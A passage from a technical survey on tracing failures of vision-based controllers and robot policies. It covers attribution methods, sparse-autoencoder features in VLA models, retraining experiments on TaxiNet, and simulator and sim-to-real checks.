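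| Corruption | Measured removal benefit | Model's estimate | Sol's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-darkness | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Fog | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Blur | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Added object | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

Sol ranked the corruptions correctly but blamed the harmless object far too much. The other two columns match closely, but the measured benefits include the episodes used for training, so a model that had simply memorized the failure rate for each condition would match them just as well. The researchers also ran blur and fog together, but the table covers only single corruptions, so it doesn't show whether the method handles interactions on hardware.

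In one demonstration, the conditions changed during a run. The predicted risk stayed low when a distractor appeared, rose with blur and fog, and approached 1 in near-darkness. After the light was restored, the predicted risk fell and the robot finished the task.

The method can attribute a failure only to types of corruption labeled in the training data. An unforeseen cause has no block of numbers to set to zero, although the researchers could often detect that an image contained something new. Every set of corruptions in the simulation test had also appeared in training, so the results don't show how well the model would handle a new combination. The method estimates average benefits for a condition, so it may be wrong about a particular scene. On clean episodes, its prediction from the first image was no better than chance.

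The model also outputs zero for any negative benefit. If some of the compensated successes that Sawada and Kasahara counted are real, removing one corruption could sometimes make a robot more likely to fail, and these estimates would not show it.

An engineer should therefore use the estimates to list possible causes, then check the important ones with paired runs. To test lighting and view, for example, the engineer would run each failed scene in four versions: unchanged, with the lighting repaired, with the view repaired, and with both repaired. Without the fourth version, an engineer who sees that neither repair helps much on its own might look elsewhere for the cause.

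## Tracing a failure to input features inside the network

The taxiing study did not determine which property of the shadow disturbed TaxiNet. Feature attribution tries to answer such questions by examining the network. It assigns each input, such as a pixel, a share of the network's output, and software draws the shares as a heatmap over the camera image. HUDD uses such heatmaps to group failures. Because a map takes seconds to compute and needs no new runs, engineers may be too quick to treat its brightest region as the cause of a failure.

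But the methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The disagreement is easier to understand if you know what each method computes.

### Three ways to compute a map

Let f(x) be one output of the network for the image x, such as the estimated distance from the line, and let xᵢ be the brightness of pixel i. Gradient saliency measures how fast the output changes when this pixel changes very slightly:

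saliency of i = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Occlusion covers the pixel, or a whole patch, with a substitute value x′ᵢ and measures the difference:

occlusion of i = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

Integrated gradients start from a baseline image x′, often completely black, and blend it gradually into the real image. The method averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

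share of i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

These shares add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

Suppose the output is f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), so one fully bright pixel is enough to raise it to its maximum of 1. Both pixels are fully bright, x = (1, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0). The sum is 2, which is above the limit, so a slight change in either pixel doesn't change the output, and both gradients are 0. Covering one pixel lowers the sum to 1 but leaves the output at 1, so occlusion also gives each pixel 0. For integrated gradients, the blended image is (α, α) and the output is min(1, 2α). The gradient for each pixel is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so each pixel gets 0.5.

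| Method | Shares of the two pixels | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0 and 0 | the effect of a very small change |
| Occlusion, one pixel at a time | 0 and 0 | the effect of covering this pixel alone |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | a share of the total change from the baseline |

All three results are correct. This is the same overdetermination as with fog and blur, when either was enough to make the robot fail. The zeros don't mean that these pixels have no effect on the network, and darkening one pixel doesn't cut the output in half.

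### Black pixels and a black baseline

If the baseline is black, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for any black pixel in the image, so that pixel gets no credit however strongly the network reacts to it. Sarpong and Commey list this property, called missingness, among the axioms of Shapley-based methods. It makes sense if black means "nothing there", but a shadow is dark too. Suppose a pixel in the shadow has a brightness of 0.1 and a sunlit one 0.8. If the network is equally sensitive to both along the path, the sunlit pixel gets eight times the credit. The map would show the shadow as a dark patch on a bright runway, and an engineer could wrongly conclude that the network had ignored it.

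A white baseline would give a lot of credit to the shadow but none to a pure white centerline. Sarpong and Commey show how much the choice of baseline matters with f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assign 0.5 to each pixel. With the baseline (1, 0), they assign 0 to the first pixel and 1 to the second, because only the second changes along the path.

For a suspected shadow, the most useful baseline is probably the same frame rendered without it. The factor is then zero everywhere outside the shadow, and the blended images show a fainter shadow, like one under thin cloud. The shares add up to the output with the shadow minus the output without it, which an engineer can get without attribution, by running the network on both images. The method only adds how that total is divided between the shadow's edge and its interior.

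### Unrealistic images and features that occur together

Occlusion and integrated gradients both run the network on altered images. The network might process a gray square on a runway as a marking, so the output could change because of the square itself, not because of what it covers. Integrated gradients with a black baseline blends a sunny noon image with black, and the resulting images resemble dusk. TaxiNet did badly in the dim early morning, so an attribution map for a noon image could partly reflect how the network behaves in poor light.

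The problem is worse when features always occur together. A shadow's dark interior always comes with an edge, so the network never trained on one without the other, and its response to an image with only one may be more or less arbitrary. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete if the features are collinear, meaning that they vary together. The core of the proof, which has been verified in Lean, relies on the fact that equally good models can use such features differently. Suppose a team trains TaxiNet twice, and one copy relies on the edge while the other relies on the interior. A faithful ranking has to differ between the copies, so a ranking that is the same for both must be wrong about one. The team can avoid choosing between faithfulness and stability only by leaving the two features unranked.

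### When a policy learns the wrong cue

Features that occur together can also mislead the controller during training. In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can copy the driver almost perfectly by braking whenever the light is on. On the road it drives badly, because the light comes on only after something else has made the car brake. An identical network that cannot see the dashboard learns to watch for pedestrians and drives well.

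Ordinary validation does not reveal this problem, because the light and the braking also occur together in the held-out recordings. De Haan and colleagues trained policies to play Pong with the player's previous action printed on the screen as a number. These policies predicted the expert's actions better than policies trained without the number, but scored lower when they played. Their paper also reproduces results from an earlier driving study, in which a policy that received the car's past positions had a lower prediction error than one without them (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989) but about twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38 on average, with a large spread).

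*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes reliance on previous actions as a widespread form of the problem. Robot arms can also rely on the wrong object. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a cup always stands next to a bowl during training, and the robot learns to find the cup by looking at the bowl.

Integrated gradients with a black baseline give dark pixels almost no credit, so the resulting heatmap hides features whose darkness matters. In the frame where the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, it fails because the brake light is off, but the heatmap barely highlights the light. An engineer should therefore also compute heatmaps for frames in which the car did brake, where a bright spot on the brake light would be a valuable warning.

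De Haan and colleagues identify the right cues by experiment. They train one policy that works with any subset of its inputs, then compare subsets by letting the policy act or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations. Because n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets, the method fits a simple model to the results instead of trying them all. *Fighting Copycat Agents* points out that this work used simplified environments with a misleading cue added on purpose. Later methods try to prevent the confusion during training, for example by randomly masking whole objects or, in *GABRIL* (2025), by using recordings of where people looked.

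### Maps that survive random weights

Some saliency maps hardly depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output down, and recomputed the maps. A map that explains learned behavior should change completely. Plain gradient maps did change, but maps made by guided backpropagation, a variant that passes only positive signals backward, stayed much the same after the upper layers were randomized. These maps look convincing because they show a crisp outline of the object, but the outline comes mostly from the image.

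Integrated gradients can have a milder form of this weakness. With a black baseline, the method multiplies each pixel's brightness by its average gradient. A white centerline on dark asphalt would therefore stand out even if the gradients were noise. An engineer can check for this by computing a second map from a copy of the network with random weights. If the centerline is as prominent in the second map, its prominence in the first is not evidence that the trained network uses it.

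### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit that applies to every method that is both complete and linear. Here, a method is complete if the shares add up to the output minus its average over the baseline. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the share it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which applies the Shapley value to a network's inputs, have both properties.

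Suppose an engineer wants to know how the output behaves when feature j moves up to δ away from its current value. The engineer has two possibilities in mind, such as "the output rises" and "the output stays the same". The theorem has two conditions:

- The feature can take every value in this interval and somewhat beyond, and the baseline gives some weight to values outside the interval.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. For either behavior, it contains every model that behaves this way near the image and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks, a very common type, meet this condition at moderate size if the two behaviors are themselves piecewise linear.

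Then, for any test that uses only the attributions,

true negative rate ≤ 1 − true positive rate

where both rates are the worst case over all models with the behavior in question. A coin toss achieves the same.

One pixel is enough to see why. Its brightness is 0.5 and the baseline is 0. With a single feature, completeness fixes the share at f(0.5) − f(0), which is the same for these three networks:

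| Output for brightness x | Share of the pixel | Effect of brightening it slightly |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.5 | the output rises |
| min(0.5, 2x) | 0.5 | none |
| min(4x, 1.5 − 2x) | 0.5 | the output falls |

The share depends on the whole path from black to the current brightness, but the engineer asked only about the end of that path. The theorem also covers groups of features, so treating all the shadow's pixels as one feature does not avoid the problem.

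The plain gradient does better here. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. For larger changes it can fail too, as the example with two bright pixels showed. For a linear model, all the common methods give the right answer.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ten real networks for each of eight datasets. They checked how well each method could tell whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Simpler methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. The image results may understate how well the methods would work for an engineer who suspects a shadow. The experiments treated each pixel as a feature and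 changed one at a time by up to 10% of its range, which hardly affects the output of most image networks. A shadow changes thousands of pixels at once, and the experiments did not test such groups.

### The defense: say what is being compared

One objection to the theorem is that it concerns the worst model in a huge class, and training may produce models that behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their proof does not rule this out, which is why they ran the experiments.

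Sarpong and Commey offer a different defense, tracing many well-known failures to choices that researchers make but don't report, such as the baseline, the path from the baseline to the image, or the definition of an absent feature. Two maps that disagree may both be correct for different comparisons, so asking which one is correct often makes no sense. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices. They also distinguish attribution from causal analysis and warn that, unless further assumptions hold, most attributions are associations relative to some reference.

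This argument is a good defense of the f = x₁x₂ example and the shadow-free baseline, where the question and the baseline match. The theorem still applies, because it holds for any baseline that meets the first condition, whether or not the baseline is reported. It shows that methods that satisfy two reasonable requirements can be useless for a question about small changes. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly summarize it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

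Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then querying the network directly. Suppose the output can't change by more than the feature does, and the engineer wants to detect whether a change of up to 0.05 in one feature can move the output by 0.01. Their formula gives the chance of detecting this with n random queries as

1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01/0.05)ⁿ = 1 − 0.6ⁿ

Five queries give 92%. For ten features that can vary independently, such as ten pixels, the researchers estimate that reaching over 90% would take about 20,000 queries. This favors using scene parameters instead of pixels, because a simulator that can fade a shadow in and out lets one feature control thousands of pixels.

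### One frame out of a whole run

Failures are harder to trace in controllers than in image classifiers because a map explains one output for one frame, while a controller's failure involves a whole trajectory. A 30-second run at 20 frames per second has 600 frames. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests on the LIBERO tasks, the policy π0.5 computes ten actions at a time, each with seven numbers, so there are 70 possible maps for a single moment.

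The right frame usually comes before the critical time point. In a modular system, a better choice is the first frame in the series of estimation errors that led to the violation. With an end-to-end policy, the engineer has to use the first visible departure from successful runs, which may come well after the policy's mistake.

The choice of frame matters because of what lies between a pixel and the failure. For a small change to a pixel in frame t,

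effect on the largest deviation = (effect of the steering at t on the largest deviation) × (effect of the pixel on the steering at t)

A gradient map gives only the last factor. An engineer can estimate the other by re-running the failure with a small change to the steering at one moment. As an invented example, a one-degree change at 4.0 seconds might add 30 cm to the largest deviation, while the same change at 6.8 seconds adds 1 cm. The map for the earlier frame then deserves far more attention, even if its colors are fainter.

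A map of a single frame also can't show how long a disturbance lasts. Torfah and colleagues explained that TaxiNet recovered from a short patch of skid marks but not from a long band, yet a single-frame map could look the same in both cases. Averaging maps over many frames keeps some of this information, but the average is blurred because a shadow or marking moves through the image as the vehicle drives.

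For VLA policies, hiding an image region for the whole run avoids having to choose which frame to test. *LIBERO-VPro* masked regions this way and measured the effect on the robot's success. Such tests need many runs, but they show what affects the failure rather than what affects one output. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that vision dominates the behavior of the three robot policies it studied over more than 25,000 episodes, so the image is a sensible place to look for causes.

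### Separating the activations

Engineers can look in the network's activations for the faulty computation, instead of tracing the failure all the way back to the pixels. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because a network represents more quantities than a layer has activations. It stores them in overlapping directions, an arrangement researchers call superposition.

A layer with two numbers can represent three quantities by assigning them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first quantity is present, the activation is (1, 0). Its measurements along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero recovers the right answer. If the first two are both present at full strength, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Setting negative values to zero then leaves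 the right two quantities, but at half their strength. The scheme works as long as few quantities are present at once.

A sparse autoencoder tries to find such directions automatically. It turns an activation x into a longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds x from them:

features = ReLU(W·x + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero

x̂ = constant + sum over features of (strength × direction)

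Training minimizes

(distance between x and x̂)² + λ × (sum of all strengths)

where a larger λ leaves fewer features active. Training uses no labels, so someone then has to work out what each feature means.

### MIND: naming, steering and detecting

Ahmed and colleagues built MIND (Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Diagnosis) on this idea. For the policy OpenVLA, their autoencoder turns the 4,096 numbers at one layer into 16,384 features, about 50 of which are active at a time. The autoencoder separately processes each token, the unit a policy works with, such as an image patch, an instruction word or a component of the next action.

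MIND names features from a fixed list of concepts. Some describe the state of the scene, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe the policy's next decision, such as "gripper closing". A feature gets a concept's name if the concept is true at least 90% of the time the feature fires, and the feature fires in at least 5% of the cases where the concept is true. An active feature is therefore informative, but an inactive one may mean little, since the feature could be inactive in most cases where its concept is true. The researchers repeated this naming check on new starting positions and a new task.

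A feature's name shows only that the feature and the concept occur together. To test whether the policy acts through a feature, the researchers clamped it, fixing it at 1.5 times its highest recorded value throughout a run. In OpenVLA, clamping raised the share of steps in the named direction from between 0% and 25% to at least 92% for 12 of 14 motion concepts. The share rose less for the other two, both downward movements. Clamping other features had little effect.

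The policy π0.5 did the opposite of what the names suggested:

| Clamped feature | Direction measured | No clamp | Clamped | Other features clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, "move up" | up | 14% | 100% | 13% |
| OpenVLA, "move down" | down | 35% | 54% | 20% |
| π0.5, "move toward +x" | +x | 36% | 6% | 48% |
| π0.5, a weak match for "move toward −x" | +x | 36% | 100% | 22% |

The OpenVLA rows come from one of three groups of tasks. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the feature names for π0.5 are correct, because directions they fitted to labeled data without an autoencoder also pointed against the change that would produce the named movement. They conclude that the reversal lies in how π0.5 encodes its decisions. If so, the feature would still identify the right axis, but suppressing "move toward +x" to stop a robot from drifting that way might make the drift worse.

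Clamping shows that a feature can move the arm when set to an unusually high value, but not that the feature caused a particular failure. To show that, the researchers would have had to suppress the feature in failed runs and check whether the robot then succeeded.

MIND detects failures well in simulation. Its monitor reads the named features and raises an alarm when their activity departs from that of successful runs. AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a failed run higher than a successful one, where 0.5 is chance. On π0.5, MIND's monitor reached an AUROC of 0.991 and raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs, compared with 0.988 and 6% for a monitor that used the full activations. On OpenVLA, the two monitors' AUROCs were within 0.02 of each other. On a real robot, the main monitors of both kinds scored between 0.60 and 0.74, and the uncertainty ranges included chance. The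 researchers attribute this to the operator, who stopped failing runs after about two seconds.

Diagnosis was much less successful. The alarm score is a weighted sum, so MIND can divide it exactly among the concepts:

score − average score in successful runs = sum of weight × (current value − average value in successful runs)

A language model summarizes the largest terms in a short note. This is feature attribution again, with successful runs as the baseline. Because the monitor is linear, dividing its score among the features avoids the problems described above, but it explains why the monitor raised an alarm, not why the robot acted as it did. For example, an inactive "bowl grasped" feature raises the score whenever the robot isn't holding a bowl, whatever the reason.

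The note's failure category was correct for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, while a simple mechanical rule applied to the same record was correct for 16. The note's category was also correct for about a third of the π0.5 failures and for 3 of 8 failures on the real robot's stove task. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to the list of concepts, which does not cover the task phases that distinguish the failures. Even a correct category, such as a missed grasp, would not identify a shadow or anything else in the scene as the cause.

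### Do the features generalize?

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more pessimistic account of such features. It classes features as general if they respond to the same kind of event in many episodes, and as memorized if they respond to one scene or a few recordings. By this measure, 99.55% of OpenVLA's features were memorized. For π0.5, the share was 97.37% after training on LIBERO and 89.19% after training on DROID, a much more varied collection of real robot recordings. If this classification is right, a feature that explains a failure in one scene may not help with the same failure elsewhere.

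Ahmed and colleagues argue that this result depends on the method. Swann and colleagues averaged the activations of all tokens in a frame before fitting their autoencoder, and this averaging mixes the image, the instruction and the robot's state. They did this mainly because a frame has over 768 tokens, too many to store, and because each step of the robot is one observation and one action. They also tried averaging less and found the resulting features promising but generally harder to interpret. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, cite evidence from *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that processing tokens separately is essential for preserving a policy's actions.

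The classification has a weakness of its own. Swann and colleagues labeled 30 features by hand for each training dataset and fitted a formula to four statistics. For LIBERO it is

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89 × activations per episode + 1.80 × share of episodes + 0.52 × peak strength − 0.36 × duration)

where σ squeezes the sum into a probability, and duration is a fraction of the episode. Consider a feature that fires once in every episode, with a peak of 0.5, for a tenth of the time. The sum is −0.29 and the probability is 43%, so the formula would class it as memorized even though it responds in every episode. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that some features do not fit their two categories.

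The evidence that features generalize is also limited. On OpenVLA, at most 59 of the 16,384 features in each MIND autoencoder still matched their state or decision label at new starting positions. That is under half a percent, about the same as the share of general features that Swann and colleagues found. The two shares are not directly comparable, because features outside MIND's list of concepts could generalize too. MIND's new tasks were also fairly similar to the old ones. Swann and colleagues note that in each of two LIBERO task groups, all ten tasks share one basic scene. A feature could work on an unseen task there and still depend on that scene.

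Both teams found features that can be used to steer a robot. When Swann and colleagues strengthened a feature that is normally active when the robot is above an object and about to grasp it, the robot hovered over the object without picking it up. They warn, however, that steering with many clearly interpretable features has unpredictable effects or hardly any.

### What the autoencoder leaves out

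A failure can also lie in the part of the activation that the autoencoder does not capture. Jin and colleagues replaced the activations at one OpenVLA layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The robot's success rate fell from 68% to zero, even though the reconstruction explained 99.9% of the activations' variation. They think that small errors changed the selected actions and accumulated until the robot stalled. The same replacement hardly affected π0.5. MIND leaves the policy's activations in place while it monitors, so it avoids this problem. But its autoencoder for one group of OpenVLA tasks left about 20% of the variation unexplained, and no named feature can reveal a fault in that part.

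Removing single features had equally uneven effects. In OpenVLA, removing features whose activity changed at key moments of the task lowered success by 19 percentage points on average, while removing random ones made no difference. In π0.5, removing any single feature from the image-and-language part had little effect, but removing one highly ranked feature from the part that computes the actions usually stopped the robot from succeeding at all. Jin and colleagues interpret this last result as broad sensitivity, not as evidence that the features represent particular events. Removing such a feature from a failed run would therefore help little in identifying the cause, because the robot would probably fail whether or not that feature had caused the original failure.

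### From a highlighted feature to a targeted test

Maps and features are most useful for deciding what to test. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats autoencoder features as hypotheses for controlled experiments. Suppose the maps for several failures of the vehicle on the line are bright along the edge of its shadow. The engineer first checks that the edge is less prominent in successful frames and in maps from a network with random weights, then re-runs the failures with a soft-edged shadow that is just as dark in the middle, and again with only a thin dark outline. If most of the runs succeed with the soft shadow and the outline alone still causes failures, the edge is a better explanation than the dark interior.

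An internal feature has no direct counterpart in the scene, so the engineer must also find out what it responds to. The engineer can collect the frames in which the feature activates most strongly, from both successful and failed runs, and look for something they share. If this is again the shadow, removing it should both stop the feature from activating and prevent the failures. The engineer then leaves the shadow in place and suppresses only the feature, separately suppressing a random feature of similar strength as a control. If suppressing the original feature also prevents the failures, the shadow probably acts through that feature. If the runs still fail, the feature may only accompany the problem, or the network may have other ways of responding to the shadow.

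## Checking a diagnosis by retraining and in the real world

A targeted test can establish that shadows cause failures in one network and one simulator. Engineers usually also want to know whether training the network on the diagnosed condition removes the failures, and whether the same failures would happen on a real runway or with a real robot.

### Retraining TaxiNet

After diagnosing TaxiNet, Fremont and colleagues retrained it, at first without targeting any particular problem. They drew new configurations from the program that had generated the tests, captured one image from each, and trained a new network with the same number of images and the same training settings. The new network met the requirement in 82% of about 4,000 new runs, up from 55%. With a Halton sequence instead of random draws, the figure was 83%, and the share of runs that left the runway fell from 9.1% to 0.6%. Performance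 was now consistent across the day under every type of cloud, but the aircraft still failed at the runway crossing.

For the next network, the team took half of the training images from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 m, which includes the crossing. Only a fifth had come from that stretch before. Another 35% came from the first 400 m, where the retrained network was also weak. The total number of images stayed the same, so the rest of the runway supplied only a quarter as many as before. This network met the requirement in 86% of runs. It rarely left the runway near the crossing, although it still typically strayed several meters from the centerline there. It did worse than the two untargeted networks along the rest of the runway.

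The researchers also tried adding images to a network they had already retrained. They took the 82% network and trained it for another 20 passes through its old images plus 20% extra ones. The last three rows give the results:

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement |
|---|---|
| Original set | 55% |
| New set, drawn at random | 82% |
| New set, drawn with a Halton sequence | 83% |
| New set, half from around the crossing | 86% |
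| Random set plus 20% more of the same kind | 85% |
| Random set plus 20% from the learned failure distribution | 82% |
| Random set plus 20% from the crossing | 73% |

Adding extra images of the crossing made the network worse. The proportions don't support the explanation that it saw too many of them. The extra images came from a 200 m stretch that already supplied about 10% of the set, so its share rose to (10 + 20)/120, or 25%. A 200 m stretch around the crossing also supplied about 25% of the training images for the 86% network. That network learned from its mixture from the start, which may have mattered, and it also saw more of the beginning of the runway. Fremont and colleagues do not explain the drop. They give one result for each set of images, so part of the difference could be due to chance in training.

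### Why a repair is weak evidence about the cause

The crossing could still be the correct diagnosis despite the 73% result, because more training images may not fix a failure even when its cause is known. If the crossing hides the centerline and the edge markings, the image may not contain the information the network needs, and more images of the same place would not supply it. In that case, engineers might do better to let the controller rely on the aircraft's last known position for a few seconds. The network may also be too small to learn the new condition without getting worse at the old ones.

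Fixing a failure by retraining doesn't prove the diagnosis either. Retraining on a varied set of images removed the clear-afternoon failures, although nobody had targeted shadows. An engineer who blamed the angle of the sun could have trained the network on afternoon images and seen the same improvement, because those images contain both the low sun and the shadow. Retraining changes the whole network, so it can't isolate one factor the way switching off the shadows did.

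A more informative experiment would train two networks on equal numbers of clear-afternoon images, one set rendered with shadows and the other without, and test both with shadows on. If only the network trained with shadows improved, this would support the shadow diagnosis. If both improved equally, the original network probably lacked afternoon scenes in general, or enough data.

### Comparing with the same amount of ordinary data

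More training data often helps, whatever it contains, so Gupta and colleagues compared two ways of collecting it when they retrained their office robot. They used the failure groups to find risky parts of the environment and collected 40,000 extra samples there, which reduced the robot's failure rate from 46% to 18%. Collecting 40,000 samples uniformly instead reduced it to 34%.

Retraining on uniform data produced 12 points of the 28-percentage-point drop, so targeting accounts for the other 16. That is a large effect, though Gupta and colleagues present the experiment only as a proof of concept. The result is better evidence that the groups show where the robot fails than that they explain why. A further comparison could collect data around the places where the robot had crashed, without naming any failure modes. If retraining on that data worked equally well, the explanations would have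 added nothing beyond the locations.

The benefit of targeting can be much smaller. Attaoui and colleagues used the groups from their SAFE method to pick new images that resembled earlier failures, and compared this with picking at random from the same pool. For a network that estimates head pose, accuracy rose from 44.07% to 69.58% with SAFE's images and to 66.30% with random ones. Averaged over ten repetitions, SAFE did better for all six networks, but for four of them random images gave 84% to 96% of its improvement. Only the networks for eye openness and gaze direction depended heavily on how the images were picked, and random images slightly lowered the gaze network's accuracy.

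Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, made a similar comparison with driving policies. In their scenes, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle, and the difficulty depends on how much time the car has left when the pedestrian becomes visible. After each round of training, they generated more scenes at the difficulty levels where the policy still failed. They measured how often the policy's planned path avoided the pedestrian. For the policy ReCogDrive, a first round with equal numbers of scenes at each level raised this rate from 0.390 to 0.667. Further targeted rounds raised it to 0.751, compared with 0.691 for the same amount of training with equal numbers. Most of the total gain therefore came from adding scenes of this kind, rather than from targeting the levels where the policy failed.

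### Repairs that only avoid the problem

A policy can also avoid failures by no longer doing its task. Luo and colleagues paired each pedestrian scene with a control scene that had the same road and parked vehicle but no pedestrian, and they trained on both. When they left the control scenes out of training, ReCogDrive's rate of avoiding the pedestrian rose to 0.944, but its progress score in the control scenes fell from 0.669 to 0.224 because it had learned to brake whether or not a pedestrian was there. Another model, LAW, had an avoidance rate of 0.967 before any of this training because it hardly moved.

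Even the better version of ReCogDrive improved mostly by learning to slow down before reaching the parked vehicle, as the expert driver in its training data did. Its score for braking harder once the pedestrian appeared rose only from 0.045 to 0.185. An engineer who had diagnosed "does not react to the pedestrian" and saw fewer collisions could easily mistake this slower approach for a reaction to the pedestrian.

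### Failures that the simulator causes

Sometimes a run fails because of the simulator, even though the controller acted correctly. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that put a can in a basket and let go. Within one physics step of 4 milliseconds, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s, and it flew out. The physics engine, PhysX, had wrongly detected an overlap between the can and the basket's thin wall and pushed the two apart at once. This took less time than the gap between two video frames, so in a recording the can seems to fly off for no reason.

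On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of the policy's 44 failures included such an event. A program that groups failures by scene parameters or images would find a clear cluster, and an engineer might conclude that the policy handles baskets poorly. The substitution test would not have revealed the mistake either. The benchmark's own scripted robot, which has the true position of every object, failed on 22 can-and-basket scenes, and 16 of those failures included the same kind of event. An engineer would therefore have blamed the controller instead of the network.

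Zhou and colleagues found the cause with a targeted test on the simulator. They replayed each recorded run with the same actions but, shortly before the event, limited the speed at which PhysX separates overlapping objects. This turned 21 of the 40 failures into successes and changed none of the outcomes in 133 runs without such an event. The count of 21 may be too low, because the robot had chosen its later actions after the can flew away, and they may not suit a can that stays put. The team then traced the false overlap to a fixed threshold in PhysX's collision detection and corrected it. The policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs, compared with 89 before.

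How common these events are depends on the physics engine. In LIBERO, the source of many of the robot results in earlier sections, Zhou and colleagues found them in only 2 of 400 runs. LIBERO uses a different engine, MuJoCo, which separates overlapping objects more gradually.

Rendering can mislead a vision-based controller in a similar way. A simulated shadow may have a harder edge than a real one, or a simulated runway may lack the dirt that would make the shadow less conspicuous. Fremont and colleagues ran all their TaxiNet tests in X-Plane, so they showed that X-Plane's shadows disturb the network. Real shadows probably do too, but confirming this would require testing the network on them.

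### Rebuilding simulated scenes in a room

Leclerc and colleagues checked their image classifier's simulation results in a real room for which they had a 3D model, using real objects that they could also render. For each object, they chose five simulated scenes that the classifier had got right and five it had got wrong. They then rebuilt each scene by hand, using a phone app to match the object's position to the rendering, and photographed it.

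The classifier's result on the photograph, right or wrong, matched its result on the rendering in 85% of cases. Half of the chosen scenes were errors, so a classifier that got every photograph right would have matched in only 50% of cases. Most of the simulated errors must therefore have been real weaknesses. Agreement was lower for metallic objects such as a hammer and a drill. The scanning method that produced some of the 3D models can't capture how shiny a surface is and tends to record reflections as part of the object's color.

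This experiment tested whether errors found in simulation also occur in the real world, but not whether they have the same causes. To check the diagnosis of the coffee mug, the researchers would have had to photograph a real mug from one viewpoint, first empty and then with water, milk and coffee in turn. This would be easy, as would similar checks of many other diagnoses from simulation. The pair of runs that differ in only one factor is most worth repeating in the real world.

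### From simulation to a test track

Real tests take much more work with a moving vehicle. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a car running the Apollo driving software, which detected obstacles mainly with lidar. The car had to turn right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. The team built a detailed simulation of a test track in California and ran 1,294 simulated tests. They counted a test as unsafe if the centers of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other, which happened in 2% of the tests. They then repeated seven of the tests on the track with a pedestrian dummy. Setting up took about eight people half a day, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes.

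| Result in simulation | Test cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe | 5 | 15 | 1 |

The simulation therefore predicted well which tests were dangerous, but not how a particular run would go. One case had a minimum distance of 5.85 m in simulation and 1.94 m in one of its track runs. In another, the minimum distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m over five track runs with the same intended settings. Some of this variation came from the equipment, which required a person to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Repeated simulations of a single test also differed. The simulator itself was deterministic, so this variation must have come from the driving software or its connection to the simulator.

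The researchers also replayed the logs to find out why the car had behaved unsafely. In one run of the first unsafe test case, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second, and the car hit the dummy. In another run, it switched between yielding and overtaking. Of the three unsafe runs of the second test case, they attributed one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path and two to planning. These are hypotheses from logs, but if they are right, a single row of an error table can contain failures with different causes. The study does not report whether the simulated failures had the same causes as the real ones, so the match of five in eight applies only to outcomes.

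### Matching success rates without matching failures

Most comparisons of simulation and reality use success rates, because developers want to know which policy is best. In *MANIGUARD* (2026), simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.91 over 12 matched settings. For diagnosis, a more useful result from the same study is that one policy, GR00T N1.6, opened a drawer only after knocking an object over, both in simulation and on the real robot.

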